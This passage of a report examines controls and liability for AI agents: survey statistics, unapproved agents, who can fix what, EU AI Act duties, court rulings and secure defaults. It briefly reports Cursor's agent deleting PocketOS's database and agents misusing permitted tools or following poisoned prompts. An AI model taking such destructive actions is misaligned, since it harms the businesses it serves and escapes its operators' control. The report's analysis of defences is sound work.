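Deloitte's survey comes closest to measuring runtime controls. About 80% of the organizations surveyed lacked mature capabilities such as limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and audit trails. Because the figure combines several capabilities, it might include an organization that blocks dangerous calls but keeps poor logs. Backslash Security's *2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026) found that 63% of 536 security practitioners couldn't see where AI was running or what it exposed. Practitioners without that visibility can't reliably report how their agents are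 controlled.

| Source | Figure | Who or what it counts | What it measures | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Over 80% | Fortune 500 companies | At least one active agent built with Microsoft's tools | Sells Agent 365, which manages agents |
| Microsoft | 47% | 1,725 data security leaders | Any specific generative AI control | Sells data security software |
| McKinsey | About 30% | About 500 organizations | A score for agent governance and controls | Advises companies on AI |
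| Emerging Europe, on IBM | 68% | 602 breached organizations | No finished AI policy | IBM sells identity and security products |
| IBM | 92% | Organizations with an AI-related breach | No proper AI access controls | The same |
| Deloitte | About 80% | Surveyed organizations | No mature agent governance, including monitoring | Advises companies on AI |

In a useful survey, researchers would ask whether software outside the model checks the arguments of an agent's tool calls before they run, and for which tools. They would also have to test some of the answers, since respondents may not know.

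### How an uncontrolled agent comes about

An agent can end up running without controls even if nobody decided that it should. Suppose a marketing employee at a shop builds an agent in March to handle refund requests. It's a two-week trial, so she doesn't tell the IT staff, and she connects it to the payment service with her own login. It works well, and her colleagues start relying on it. In May she moves to another department, and the agent keeps issuing refunds.

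The shop's security staff can't restrict an agent they haven't found. In IBM's study, incidents involving unapproved AI tools reached 43%, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Emerging Europe. Only 29% of the organizations regularly audited for such tools. Emerging Europe suggests looking in network traffic, login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions. These checks are more likely to find the refund agent than a reminder about acceptable use.

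Because the agent uses her login, the payment service records its refunds under her name, so nobody can tell which ones she approved, and blocking the agent means blocking her too. Fewer than half of the organizations in IBM's study secured the separate credentials that machines and agents use. TechTarget describes "permission creep", in which developers give agents powerful keys to make systems easier to connect. The token that let Cursor's agent delete PocketOS's database had a similar weakness.

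An agent can be left without an owner when the person responsible for it changes jobs. Ben Beath of Avanade, a Microsoft services company, doesn't let an agent go live without a named person to contact if it breaks. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, he said that the question of whom to contact surprisingly often "has no real answer". In the trust survey, organizations with clear ownership of responsible AI scored an average of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without it. Clear ownership may improve controls, or well-run organizations may be better at both.

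The trial also never ended. McKinsey warns that AI projects multiply in the pilot stage without adequate oversight, and more than a third of the organizations in a report from Netskope (2026), a security vendor, had several teams deploying AI tools under no shared policy. Neither source includes a figure for how many pilots became permanent. A simple precaution would be to give every trial a credential that expires on its planned end date, so that someone has to decide whether to continue it.

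### Who can fix what

Five parties can reduce the risk from an agent, and each has different information and powers.

| Party | Example | What it can do | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | OpenAI, Anthropic | Train the model to resist injected instructions | Guarantee resistance, or know which payments are legitimate |
| Framework maker | LangChain, AutoGPT | Fix bugs, supply controls and choose safe defaults | Write a business's rules |
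| Tool provider | A payment service, Railway | Offer narrow credentials, limits and delays | Tell whether a permitted request is a mistake |
| Deployer | The shop | Choose the tools, credentials, rules and approvals | Repair the model or another company's API |
| User | The shop's employee | Review actions and report problems | Catch every error in a long series of approvals |

GitHub fills several of these roles for the Copilot cloud agent. It supplies the software around the model, runs the sandbox and hosts the code, so it can prevent more harm than LangChain can. LangChain's library runs on computers that the company doesn't control.

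The makers' documents put much of the responsibility on customers. LangChain's security policy leaves it to developers to limit an agent's credentials. AutoGPT releases its platform under the Polyform Shield License and AutoGPT Classic under the MIT License. Both licenses provide the software "as is" and disclaim liability for damage. GitHub's terms for Copilot have long made customers responsible for the suggestions they include in their code. That wording suits code completion better than an agent that runs commands, because an agent can delete a file before the customer has decided whether to accept the command.

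These documents don't settle who must compensate an outsider who is harmed. A customer whose refund went to a thief never accepted AutoGPT's license and would probably claim against the shop. The license would matter if the shop then tried to recover its loss from AutoGPT.

### Providers and deployers in EU law

The EU AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for professional purposes.

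One company can be both the provider and the deployer. Suppose a bank uses LangChain to build an agent that decides whether people qualify for loans. The Act generally treats assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The bank is the provider because it developed the agent and put it into service, and the deployer because it uses the agent. LangChain supplied a component and would not normally become the provider of the bank's system. If the bank bought a finished lending agent instead, the seller would be the provider, unless the bank substantially modified the agent or sold it under its own name.

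The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. This division is sensible because a provider can build a stop button but can't make sure that the deployer has someone watching. But most coding and email agents fall outside the high-risk category, so these duties wouldn't cover a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

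The high-risk duties also haven't started, because an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as Emerging Europe explains. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as lending and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

### Rulings on liability

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot only gave information, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an agent that a company had authorized to act.

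In March 2026, a US federal judge provisionally barred Perplexity's Comet browser from using customers' password-protected Amazon accounts to shop for them. She found that Amazon was likely to show that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity appealed. The order suggests that a user's consent may not protect an agent's maker from a claim by the site the agent enters, though it was not a final finding of liability.

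Since January 1, 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was at fault, and Crane, Cursor and Railway might dispute who was at fault after a loss like PocketOS's. Neither ruling decides how a deployer, an agent's maker and a tool provider should share such a loss.

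Regulators have assigned responsibility more easily where a specific duty already existed. For example, the market access rule made Knight Capital responsible for the controls on its order router.

### What the main guidance asks for

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a Top 10 for agentic applications. According to an article in The Hacker News that promotes the vendor Token Security, the list includes tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. The list is most useful to developers deciding what to defend against. For the shop's refund agent, tool misuse would include using a permitted refund tool to send money to the wrong person.

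The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) focuses more on how an organization manages risk. Its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organizations inventory their AI systems, define who is responsible for them and have a way to switch them off. Those steps would have exposed the shop's ownerless agent, but they don't include a check on each refund. McKinsey points out that NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework doesn't yet fully account for agents that act at their own discretion.

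Government guidance from 2026 on the careful adoption of agentic AI covers technical and organizational concerns. The Hacker News summarizes its five risk areas as privilege, authentication, accountability, design and behavior. The guidance is the only one of the three that is specific to agents and written by governments, but it is advisory.

All three support narrow access and clear responsibility. Rittenhouse and Johnson, of AWS and the SANS Institute, are more specific and place the control at the tool call. Help Net Security reports that they call refusing tool calls by default the most critical design pattern for agent security, because it still works when the model misbehaves or someone has poisoned its prompt. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) similarly recommends narrow permissions "continuously enforced at runtime". A deployer could follow a framework's advice on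 inventories and ownership and still not enforce permissions at runtime.

### Safer defaults or the deployer's choice?

The best argument for secure defaults is that many people never change the settings they're given. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) examined data from more than 1,200 organizations and found that 80% of deployments on SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running AI models, kept all five core insecure defaults. SageMaker isn't an agent framework, Orca sells cloud security, and some of those deployments may have been harmless experiments. But developers who leave insecure defaults in place on a cloud service probably don't consistently change them in LangChain either.

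Deployers may also lack the skills to add the missing controls. In McKinsey's trust survey, nearly 60% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to responsible AI practices. A framework maker can hire a few specialists to design a safe default once, so that thousands of small companies don't each have to find someone who understands the problem.

The argument for leaving controls to deployers is that they know the context, while a framework maker can't tell whether a $5,000 refund is fraud or routine for a furniture shop. Strict defaults can also backfire if people switch them off altogether, as many Claude Code users do with approval prompts.

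A framework maker that doesn't know the right limit has a good reason not to set one for the deployer, but a weaker reason not to make the deployer choose. The framework could, by default, block a refund tool until the developer sets or waives a limit. The Copilot cloud agent's firewall is a partial precedent, since it stays on unless customers turn it off.

Cost is also becoming a weaker objection to runtime controls, since several are now free. Nvidia announced an open-source safety platform on September 28, 2026 that combines monitoring, restricted workspaces and access enforcement, according to IT Brew. Someone still has to configure these tools, and small deployers are the least likely to have the time.

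Tool providers can sometimes help without anyone configuring anything. Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours, which protects its customers from mistaken deletions, whether by an employee or by an agent on any framework.
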